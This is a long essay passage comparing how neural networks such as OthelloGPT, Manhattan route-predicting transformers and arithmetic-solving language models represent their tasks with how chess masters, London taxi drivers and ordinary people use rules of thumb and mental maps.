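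Their models are now old, and de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, remarks in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that these forecasters now understand that probabilities add to 100 per cent. But GPT-5.1 still broke this rule in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, where Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave it a search engine and had it separately answer questions from ForecastBench and variations on each one. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100 per cent, but were typically off by about 22 percentage points. For longer lists of alternatives, exactly one of which had to happen, the typical error was about 47 points.

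Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on forecasting the next day's movements in share prices. They measured inconsistency by how much a gambler could be certain of winning by betting at a model's stated odds. In one case a model gave 40.00 per cent to a small fall, 38.33 per cent to a small rise, and 81.67 per cent to a small movement in either direction, although the first two add up to 78.33. A gambler who bets on the fall, on the rise and against the combination keeps the difference whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. With a third of the stake on each bet, the profit is about 1.1 per cent of the total stake.

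The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 per cent of the stake for the most consistent model to 20 per cent for the least consistent. Andrews and Sarkar studied the most consistent one, GPT-OSS-120B, in more detail. Its answers conflicted more when the questions linked two companies or two days, and after irrelevant remarks, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. The worst remarks increased the inconsistency about tenfold. But the conflict almost disappeared when the model received all 14 questions about a share at once.

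That model could therefore produce consistent probabilities when it saw the whole set at once, but it didn't draw on such a set when the questions came separately. The results of Yuan and colleagues support this. They trained a second, smaller model to revise GPT-5.1's answers to a group of related questions together, using both the answers and GPT-5.1's reasons for them. This removed 82 to 90 per cent of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. Without the reasons, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 per cent. Evidently, GPT-5.1 had used different relevant facts for different questions without combining them.

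kleinbl00 would probably take this as proof of a bag. People make the same mistake, though, even when forecasting is their job. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although the longer story can't be the likelier one. In the question about Linda the bank teller, most people got it wrong with both statements in front of them, which is the condition under which GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly consistent.

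Practice seems to help people with this. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes a test in which some forecasters judged the chance that the Syrian government would fall within three months, and others judged the chance within six. Ordinary tournament participants gave 40 and 41 per cent, as if the extra three months hardly mattered. Superforecasters gave 15 and 24 per cent. If the risk were the same in each three-month period, a 15 per cent chance over three months would become 28 per cent over six, which is close to the superforecasters' answer. They could have used a model of how governments fall, or an easily learned heuristic of checking the length of time in the question.

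## Othello and chess

Researchers can look inside a neural network, but nobody can look inside a superforecaster to see whether they have a model of how governments fall or just a habit of checking dates. One network that researchers have examined especially closely learned the board game Othello, and the argument on Hubski began with it.

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. The rule for legal moves is the same for every square, and a person can learn it in a minute.

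### A network that never saw a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", and a computer had picked every move at random from the legal ones. They trained the network to predict the next move without telling it that there was a board, that C4 was next to B4, or that two players were taking turns. Because the moves were random, the network could learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

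On games it had never seen, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then used probes to test whether the state of the board could be read from the network's activity. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of that activity, got more than a fifth of the squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong.

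In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell was unconvinced, because nonlinear probes are powerful enough that they might have computed the board themselves from a copy of the moves. Li and colleagues had a partial answer, because the same probes got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network. Training had clearly added something, but it might have been a tidier copy of the moves rather than a representation of the board.

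Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled the matter by changing the labels. Li and colleagues had trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues used "mine", "yours" and empty instead, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes then classified 99.5 per cent of the squares correctly. The network does the same task whichever colour is to move, so it doesn't need to represent black and white as such. A linear probe for "black" would have to detect "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, which a single weighted sum can't do. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

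### Editing the board

If the network uses this board to choose its moves, then changing the board should change the moves. Nanda and colleagues changed it with simple addition:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the network's activity at some layer, p is the direction that the probe associates with, say, "B4 is mine", and α sets how far to push x along p. After the push, the network should predict the moves that would be legal if B4 had changed hands. The researchers counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Judged against the altered board, its predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the push and 0.1 with it.

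Li and colleagues had already done a more elaborate version of the experiment, in which half of the test cases were boards that no legal game can produce. On those boards, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network handled them at least as well as boards that can occur. This counts against kleinbl00's claim that a learned model has only lists of what to do in situations like those in its training data, because no training game contained anything like the impossible boards.

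### One rule and how it goes wrong

So the network represents the board accurately, and its predictions depend on that representation. This doesn't explain how the network works out the board from a list of moves. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) investigated that question in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the source of the passage that the two commenters were discussing.

The main example is a single neuron that follows this rule: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". Letters give the row and numbers the column, so the four squares form a line from the top edge of the board to the centre. D4, one of the four central squares, is never empty.

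Suppose Black has just played A4 and White is about to move, so "theirs" means black. The table shows the column, reading downwards, in two invented games.

| Square | Game 1, before and after | Game 2, before and after | The rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | empty, then black | empty, then black | – |
| B4 | white, then black | white, then white | black |
| C4 | white, then black | white, then white | black |
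| D4 | black, then black | white, then white | black |
| E4 | white, then white | white, then white | – |
| F4 | empty | empty | – |

In Game 1, the new disc and the black disc on D4 trap the two white discs between them, and the rule is right about all three squares. In Game 2, there is no black disc at the far end, so nothing in the column changes colour. Black's move is legal because it traps a white disc on A5 against a black one on A6. The rule is wrong about all three squares because it checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not the colour of the discs on them. Even the check on B4 is indirect, since it relies on another neuron that suppresses the rule if B4 does not appear earlier in the list of moves.

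The network usually gets the board right anyway, because the neuron's output is only one contribution to a running total. Suppose the network keeps a score s for B4, with positive numbers favouring black, and the probability of black is

1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The numbers here are invented. In Game 2, the score starts at −1 because of earlier evidence that B4 was white, which gives black a probability of 27 per cent. The A4 rule adds 2, raising the score to +1 and the probability to 73 per cent. Then other neurons respond to the white discs further down and subtract 4, leaving a score of −3 and a probability of 5 per cent. Lin and colleagues often saw the probabilities for a square rise and fall from layer to layer, and the network took longer to settle on the right answer when the A4 rule had misfired.

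The network uses similar methods to get from the board to the legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, such as "B4 is theirs and C4 is mine", which allows a move to A4. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly. About three quarters of the patterns had such a neuron in the network's later layers, even when the researchers counted only neurons devoted to a single square. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which helps predict legality because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

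Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network has no short algorithm for any of this. They found that the A4 rule applies to one place on the board and doesn't carry over to the equivalent squares elsewhere. The scores swing back and forth, as one would expect if the network combined many fallible rules. The network also occasionally makes an illegal move, which a short program for Othello would never do. But they couldn't rule out a short algorithm working alongside the rules. A working note for the project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces the A4 rule in detail and calls it only "natural to hypothesize" that many similar rules produce the rest of the board.

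### An accurate board and a compact method

A network can represent the board accurately without having a compact method for computing it, just as a spreadsheet of every sum you have ever done could contain the right answers without the rule for addition. People who say that the network has no model of the board usually mean that it lacks a compact method. Quanta Magazine wrote that researchers looked for "a coherent computational representation of an Othello game board" and found disconnected pieces, like the snake, tree and rope in the parable of the blind men and the elephant. Linear probes read the board almost perfectly, so this description is wrong about the board, though it may be right about the rules that produce it.

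Fallible local rules may also be close to the best method available to a network of this design, as one reader of Lin and colleagues' report suspected. A person following a game keeps a board in mind and updates it after each move. The reader pointed out that in a transformer, the finished board for move 20 exists only in the later layers, and the early layers that start working on move 21 have no access to it. The network therefore has to work out the current board almost from scratch each time, in eight steps, although a game can last 60 moves.

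Another reader doubted that a mass of local rules is the opposite of an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes many small checks, one for each square and direction. These would look unrelated if a machine made them all at once and you had never seen the program. On this view, the important question is whether a short description generates all the checks. The 1,036 patterns can all be described as a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. The researchers know that description, but nobody has shown that the network contains it.

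A person who is told that diagonal lines no longer count in Othello can apply the new rule to all 64 squares at once, but if the network has a separate detector for each pattern, someone would have to find and alter hundreds of them to make the same change.

### What later work found

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such detectors automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board with a short series of yes-or-no questions. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the layer with the clearest rules, or 45 per cent. They then chose patterns that make a particular move legal and switched off the neurons that respond to them. If a move was legal because of the chosen pattern, its probability fell below a hundredth of its previous value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent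 if it was legal because of a different pattern. (These figures leave out squares near the centre, where the effect was weaker.)

If the network uses a bag of rules, we would expect the tenfold difference, since removing one rule should leave the others intact. But in more than nine cases out of ten, the move kept more than a hundredth of its probability even without its detectors, so the network must have other ways of finding it. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, the circuits described in Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025). These circuits carry changes of ownership forward from one move to the next, so they don't fit the picture of isolated local rules. Nanda and colleagues had also found that in the second half of a game, the network often identifies the legal moves before it has finished working out the board, perhaps because most of the remaining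 empty squares are legal.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the model's internal board is more systematic than the rules that produce it. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that one can build the 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of 64 squares, from a set of codes for squares and a set of codes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". The arrangement of the square codes follows the board's rows and columns. However, the compact version still used 52 numbers to describe each of the 64 squares, so the saving is modest and the squares don't have much in common.

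Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) give stronger evidence in *MetaOthello*. They trained single networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, for example, only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line change colour. A network that learned both games represented the board in much the same way for both. The researchers could edit the board in one game using probes trained on the other, almost as well as with probes trained on the same game. Where the rules differed, a small circuit in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied. The researchers tested this on openings that were legal in both games, looking only at next moves that were legal in just one of them. Adjusting the circuit cut ordinary Othello's share of the probability from 48 per cent to 1 per cent.

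In this experiment, one change in one place alters many of the network's predictions together, which you wouldn't expect if the network were a bag of separate rules of thumb. But it had trained on 20 million games of each kind, so the experiment shows that it could organise two sets of rules it already knew, not that it could adopt a new set.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and retrained Othello networks to predict the labels from a few examples. A network that represents the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 on this test, and an identical transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained transformer was worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against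 0.84. The trained networks tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues retrained another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were still correct, so it had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task.

The network's training games also make a large difference. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 games between human players, and 5 per cent of its top predictions were illegal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes further tests by other researchers, in which this network treated a move as legal after one opening and as illegal after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly illegal games once they replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games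 did not have these problems, presumably because random play had exposed it to every sort of position. Cao and colleagues found that it still gets less reliable as a game goes on, with the total probability it gives to illegal moves rising to about 7 per cent by move 58.

Nobody has found a rule for the whole board in such a network, and the rules that researchers have found mostly concern a few squares each. But these rules jointly cover the board, and their results feed into a single representation of it that works even for impossible positions, so kleinbl00 was wrong to infer that the network has only fragments. The complaint about adaptability is better supported, since the knowledge of Othello in Vafa and colleagues' transformer did not help it when the task changed.

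### The chess master's patterns

Psychologists have spent decades working out what strong chess players know, though they can't probe players' neurons in this way. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed three players a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player 8, and a beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as a unit, rather than having better memories in general. Later experiments found that masters have a small advantage even with random positions, probably because a few familiar groups appear by chance.

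Simon and his colleagues estimated that a master knows about 50,000 of these groups. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon tested whether the groups are tied to particular squares by showing players mirror images of real positions. Every piece in a mirror image attacks and defends the same pieces as before, but the players remembered less. A master who knows a pattern on one side of the board doesn't seem to know it automatically on the other. This is very close to what Lin and colleagues found with the A4 rule, and it's the best evidence for rules of thumb in either game.

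Blindfold chess players, like the Othello network, receive moves without seeing a board. In 1991, Pertti Saariluoma read out games to players and found that masters could follow real games very accurately but did worse with random legal moves. They therefore relied partly on familiar patterns to keep track of the board. The Othello network handled random games well, having trained on 20 million of them.

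Familiar patterns can also mislead experts. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a famous five-move sequence and a less familiar three-move one. Many players found only the famous one, although they were looking for the shortest solution. When the researchers changed the position so that the famous sequence no longer worked, players of the same strength found the three-move solution. When the famous sequence was available, the experts performed at the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

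Players who had found the famous sequence said they were searching for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had, so they were mistaken about their own thinking. The effect was smaller in stronger players. If expertise were only an accumulation of patterns, one might expect the opposite, since the best players know the largest number of familiar solutions.

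### What knowing the rules adds

Chess players also look ahead. They imagine a move, work out the reply, and judge the resulting position. This is full mental simulation, and it depends on the rules, because players can't run a game forward without knowing how the pieces move. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues compared the first move that players mentioned with the one they chose after a few minutes' thought. The later choice was better on average, for experts as well as weaker players. This suggests a larger role for look-ahead than Adriaan de Groot's early studies did. He found that grandmasters did not search much deeper than strong club players, which made their skill seem to depend entirely on recognizing patterns.

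Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds separated the two abilities more clearly in 1982. They briefly showed random positions to players of different strengths. The stronger players remembered no more than the weaker ones, as Chase and Simon would have predicted. But when they had time to think about the same positions, the stronger players chose better moves. Their stored patterns were of little use in random positions, so they must have relied on something else, most likely skill at working through the consequences of moves.

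In practice, the two abilities work together. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied people playing a simpler game where the aim is to get four pieces in a row. They could predict people's moves well with a model that searches a few moves ahead and judges each position by a weighted sum of local patterns, such as three in a row with a gap. People searched further ahead as they gained experience. In this model, players use rules of thumb within the simulation to decide which lines to follow and when to stop. This is a more specific version of Mitchell's guess that people use a mixture of the two.

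A learned model can look ahead, as people do. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a strong chess network, Leela, internally represents moves it is likely to play later, and that its choice of move partly depends on these representations. The Othello network's training rewarded only legal moves, so it did not encourage looking ahead. This also limits the comparison with chess masters, whom psychologists have tested mostly on memory and on finding good moves. People find it far easier to judge whether a move is legal than to find a good one, and they can judge legality from the rule alone.

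Mitchell doubts that the network's heuristics would adapt to a ten-by-ten board. A person who knows the rule of Othello could find the legal moves there immediately, however badly they played. The network can't attempt this because its vocabulary has no tokens for the extra squares, and a network that had learned a perfect general rule would fail for the same reason. A fair test would add the new squares, retrain the network briefly, and check whether it learned their legal moves faster than a network never trained on Othello.

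## Finding the way through a city

A closed street is a fairer test of adaptability than a larger Othello board. A network that gives street directions already has tokens for every turn a detour would need, so it can at least attempt the new problem. People deal with closed streets all the time, so we can compare them with the network.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran a test of this kind on transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. The taxi-route map in the Hubski argument comes from their work.

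### Directions from lists of turns

The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a street plan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "east, north, north-east". The transformers learned to predict the next direction without seeing a map, street lengths or pictures of junctions.

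One network was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks through the streets. For pairs of places that were not in the training data, between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. Simple probes could also identify the current intersection from each network's activity in over 90 per cent of cases.

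Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to explain why a high share of legal moves proves little. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are so rarely full. A test of whether a network tracks where it is therefore has to look further ahead than the next move.

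### Does the network know where it is?

Two drivers who reach the same corner by different streets, on their way to the same address, have the same options from there. The first test checks whether a network treats them alike. The researchers gave the network one route to the corner and had it generate 30 ways to finish the journey, using only directions it assigned a probability above 1 per cent. Then they gave it the other route and checked whether it still assigned every direction in those 30 endings a probability above 1 per cent.

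The network trained on shortest routes passed for only 10 per cent of the situations, the one trained on imitation traffic for 5 per cent, and the one trained on random routes for 50 per cent. A single rejected ending counts as a failure, but the scores changed little when the researchers varied the number of endings, so the pairs that failed must usually have differed on many of them. The differences also arose further along the route, since the network trained on random routes scored 100 per cent when the researchers compared only the next turn.

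The other test checks whether a network can tell different situations apart. From one corner you may be able to go north, north and then east, while from another the same turns would lead into the river. The test uses short sequences of turns that are possible from only one of two places, and checks whether the network accepts them there and rejects them at the other. The network trained on random routes recognised almost all of these differences, while the other two recognised fewer than a quarter.

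The researchers also drew the map that the networks' directions implied. They collected 6,400 routes from the network trained on random routes, kept every intersection in its true position, and used real streets wherever they could. If a route took a turn that no real street allowed, their program added a street that let the journey continue for as long as possible. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others.

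Random errors don't explain the strange map. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. The strange map shows what the city would have to be like for all the network's routes to work, but the network doesn't contain that map. About four fifths of its routes were valid and required no false streets.

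### Forced off the route

In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a different legal one, picked at random, and let the network continue from there. They made sure the destination was still reachable. The table shows the percentage of journeys that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance at each turn | 10% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
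|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest in imitation traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

In the 1 per cent condition, each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a detour. Quanta Magazine describes this as blocking 1 per cent of the streets, which makes it sound milder than it was. Shortest routes averaged about 40 directions in the training data, so detours would disrupt about a third of journeys (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). The success rate of the network trained on shortest routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour nearly always ruined a journey.

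That network's training data contained no journeys with detours, whereas nearly all the routes used to train the random-route network had them. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games was more robust than the other Othello network. The claim that "the taxi network" collapses when it meets a detour is therefore true of only two of the three taxi networks. The one trained on random routes performed well until the researchers were overriding most of its outputs.

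Part of the remaining weakness came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer six passes through the random routes instead of one. With a 75 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, 85 per cent of its journeys were valid. They raised this figure to 95 per cent with a new method that trains the network to make its next internal state predictable from its present state and the next turn alone. This rewards the network for keeping a compact summary of where it is, which an ordinary transformer does not need because it can look back at the whole list of turns.

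The new method also made the network more likely to treat two routes to the same place alike, from 65 to 71 per cent of cases, and its map had few false streets, most of them local. This gives some support to Mitchell's guess that tight limits on memory favour general models. But training the network to predict several turns at once worked equally well on detours, so a compact summary may not be the only remedy.

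### The right angle as a rule of thumb

People certainly make the generalisation that kleinbl00 thought was beyond such a network, that "street intersections are almost always ninety degrees". It is useful in most of Manhattan but less useful in Greenwich Village, where West 4th Street crosses West 10th Street.

It also distorts what people remember. In 1979, the psychologist Richard Byrne asked 30 residents of Cambridge, England, to draw road junctions in their city. The real angles were 60 to 70 degrees or 110 to 120 degrees, but the residents drew nearly all of them close to 90.

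Moar and Bower showed in 1983 that such errors can make a person's knowledge inconsistent. They asked Cambridge residents to estimate the angles between roads, using sets of three roads that form a triangle. The estimates were biased towards right angles, and the three angles added up to more than 180 degrees, which is impossible for a triangle on a flat map.

A little algebra shows why this had to happen. Suppose that people remember each angle imperfectly and mix the memory with their expectation of a right angle:

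estimate = w × true angle + (1 − w) × 90°

Here w is the weight they give to the memory. Adding up the three estimates gives

total = 180° × w + 270° × (1 − w) = 270° − 90° × w

The total is 180 degrees only if w is 1, which means the expectation has no influence. If people give the memory and the expectation equal weight, the total is 225 degrees.

When you remember a junction only vaguely, guessing that its angle is about 90 degrees is a sensible heuristic. The rule also covers a whole city, as kleinbl00 says human rules do. But people apply it to one junction at a time, so their answers conflict with one another, which is the fault kleinbl00 finds in machines.

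### A maze with wormholes

People can also fail to notice when a place is impossible. In *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017), Warren, Rothman and colleagues had people in headsets walk through a virtual hedge maze with eight objects in it, such as a cactus and a bookcase. One version of the maze had two "wormholes" that moved anyone who walked through them to a different part of the maze, 6 or 10 metres away and turned by 90 degrees. The views at both ends matched, so there was no visible jump. You can't draw such a maze accurately on flat paper.

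The participants learned the wormhole maze about as easily as another group learned an ordinary version. When a wormhole offered a shorter route, they took it 84 per cent of the time. Then the researchers made the hedges disappear and asked people to walk straight from one object to another. For people who had learned the ordinary maze, the average starting direction was within about 4 degrees of the correct one. For those who had learned the wormhole maze, it was off by 37 degrees, close to the 45 degrees expected if they judged the direction from the route through the wormhole.

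The participants always found an object when they walked to it along the corridors from the centre of the maze, but when they set out from the far side of a wormhole, they looked for it somewhere else. The network similarly failed to treat two routes to one corner alike. Nobody in this experiment noticed anything odd about the maze. In a second experiment, one of the 11 participants mentioned "wrinkles".

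Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a labelled graph, a network of places joined by paths, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each junction. These local measurements need not fit together into one map. In *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, Ericson and Warren (2020) also favour this view after a study with three more mazes. Other researchers think that a single map could produce similar errors if it were sufficiently distorted. The wormhole maze was also inconsistent itself, so the participants' knowledge was partly an accurate record of what they had walked through. But Cambridge residents' angles didn't fit together either, even though the city's actual layout is consistent.

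### Shortcuts and detours

A labelled graph may represent geometry poorly, but it is much more useful than a list of familiar routes because a person can combine its paths in new ways. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore a new environment freely and then tested how they travelled between places. The routes and detours people used most often were ones they had not taken while exploring. They also tended to choose the shortest route over longer ones with the same number of junctions.

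The idea that animals store a layout as well as a set of habits goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who called the layout a "cognitive map" in 1948. In an experiment he ran with Charles Honzik, rats could reach food by a short, medium or long path, and learned to prefer them in that order. The short and medium paths shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, most rats ran into the block, turned back and took the long path, without trying the medium one first. A rat with only a ranking of habits would have tried the medium path next.

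Tolman's evidence for shortcuts is weaker. Rats learned a roundabout route to food, then had to choose among new paths that fanned out in different directions when that route was closed. About a third chose the path that led almost directly to where the food had been. But a lamp had shone near the food during training, so the rats might have been heading for the lamp.

kleinbl00 also mentions rats, saying that any creature that thinks will generalise, as when a rat takes a rewarded left turn into its next maze. That is an odd choice of example, because turning left wherever you happen to be is a narrow habit. The rats that avoided the medium path are better evidence for the claim. Rats may also change from one method to the other. In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, then started them from the opposite side. After eight days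 of training, most went to the place where the food had been. After 16 days, most repeated the turn they were used to making.

### How London taxi drivers plan

London taxi drivers are probably the best human navigators anyone has studied. To get a licence, they have to memorise the city's streets without using satellite navigation. Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer, Brunec and colleagues (2025), in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, asked how these drivers plan a route through a network of more than 26,000 streets. The drivers could not compare every possible route, because even with only two choices at each junction, there would be over a billion (2³⁰) possible routes of 30 streets.

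*London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies* (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025) describes a study in which 43 drivers were given a start and a destination and asked to call out the streets and turns in order. The researchers used the length of each pause as a measure of thinking time. The timings suggested that, before saying anything, the drivers had settled the most complicated junctions, even distant ones, and then filled in the rest. If they had planned strictly from the first street to the last, they should have slowed down as they went along. They also paused for longer over longer streets, as if they were picturing the real city rather than reciting a list.

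A companion analysis, *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning* (Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues, 2025), found that the drivers thought for about 14 seconds before naming the first street, then named another every 1.8 seconds on average. They were quicker to name streets that drivers regard as district boundaries, which suggests that they had first planned the journey roughly by district.

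All of this is consistent with drivers consulting an internal model of London, but the evidence is indirect. If drivers do the hard work before they speak, you might expect those who think longer at the start to be faster afterwards. Griesbauer and colleagues found no such relationship, though a difficult route could lengthen both times and hide it. Drivers also train and take exams by calling out routes, so the task was as familiar to them as ordinary journeys were to the network.

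Learned models can also plan through key junctions. Daniel McNamee, one of the researchers, says the experts' method is qualitatively different from that of AI systems. But *Learning to Decompose* describes transformers that learned to predict shortest paths through networks of connected places and came to favour intermediate goals much as people do.

### Closed streets in London

The drivers in the 2025 study were told to ignore temporary obstructions, so *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding* (Spiers and Maguire, 2008) is a better comparison for the detour test. In that study, 20 London taxi drivers drove imaginary customers through a video game that reproduced about 110 kilometres of central London's roads, including its one-way systems. The game's designers had closed some of the streets, and the customer changed the destination partway through every journey.

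All the drivers completed the task, and 94 per cent of their routes were efficient, meaning that they kept getting closer to the destination as far as one-way streets and closures allowed. Afterwards, the drivers watched a recording and described their thoughts during the task. They often changed their plans because a street was closed, but most of the time they were "coasting", without thinking about the route. Many used simple strategies, such as first finding a road that pointed towards the destination and working out the rest later. So they planned using rules of thumb that they could apply from wherever they were.

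The drivers clearly coped better than the network trained on shortest routes, which rarely recovered from one forced turn. But that network is a poor comparison because it hadn't been trained on detours. Several drivers remarked that closed streets are common in London, so they had practised detours for years. The network trained on random routes had also been trained on detours, and it almost always reached its destination even when the researchers overruled half of its turns.

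The drivers also had the advantage of seeing the streets. If a driver remembers a left turn that doesn't exist, they see a wall and drive on, but a network that makes the same mistake fails the whole journey. A driver who gets lost can read a street sign, while the network must work out its position from the list of turns. People are much less precise without anything to look at. When the hedges vanished in Warren and colleagues' ordinary maze, the direction in which the same person set off typically varied by about 28 degrees between attempts.

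In other respects, the comparison favours the network, which had far more practice. A driver who carries 20 customers a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years will make 200,000 journeys. The network trained on random routes had about 450 times as many. It took that many partly because no knowledge of streets was built into the network, whereas a trainee taxi driver already knows that two right turns leave you facing the way you came, and that a road is in the same place whichever end you approach it from.

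A taxi driver's knowledge of London may be less useful elsewhere than kleinbl00's remarks about hopscotch and tai chi suggest. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* describes earlier tests in which taxi drivers took longer than other people to learn where 16 objects lay on a table, and remembered fewer of the positions.

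## Arithmetic in the head and on paper

The addition that children learn at school works for any two numbers, however long, whereas a taxi driver's knowledge of London applies to one city. Arithmetic should therefore be kleinbl00's strongest case. If the reply is right, people learn general procedures for sums, while a language model learns thousands of patchwork rules. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* likewise mentions arithmetic, along with route planning, as something transformers probably do with collections of heuristics.

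### A subtraction made of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that language models use to solve arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. The model had to give the answer as its next token, without writing out any steps. It reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it receives 226 as one symbol rather than three digits.

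To find out which neurons mattered, the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with its activity during a different sum and measured how much the answer's probability changed. About 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each of the later layers, or 200 per layer, were enough to get the sums right. One neuron was active in subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular last digits. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons followed a recognisable pattern of this kind.

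The table shows how such rules could produce 158. The first rule is real, but the other rules and all the scores are invented.

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The answer is even | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The answer is between 140 and 165 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

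No single rule selects 158, but the four together do, because it is the only number that fits them all. Without the rule about the last digit, seven other even numbers would fit equally well.

The researchers similarly switched off all the neurons of one type in the real network. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that the type applied to, and by less on other sums. Another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, got almost no sums right when they switched off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer.

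The models' mistakes don't seem to come from a lack of relevant neurons. On the sums Llama3-8B got wrong, more neurons were relevant, on average, than on the sums it got right, but they did slightly less to raise the correct answer's score.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and it looks like one. But a neuron can respond to the size of an answer only if its input weights perform a rough subtraction or an earlier layer has already done so. A list of rules about answers doesn't explain that subtraction.

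### Numbers as positions on a dial

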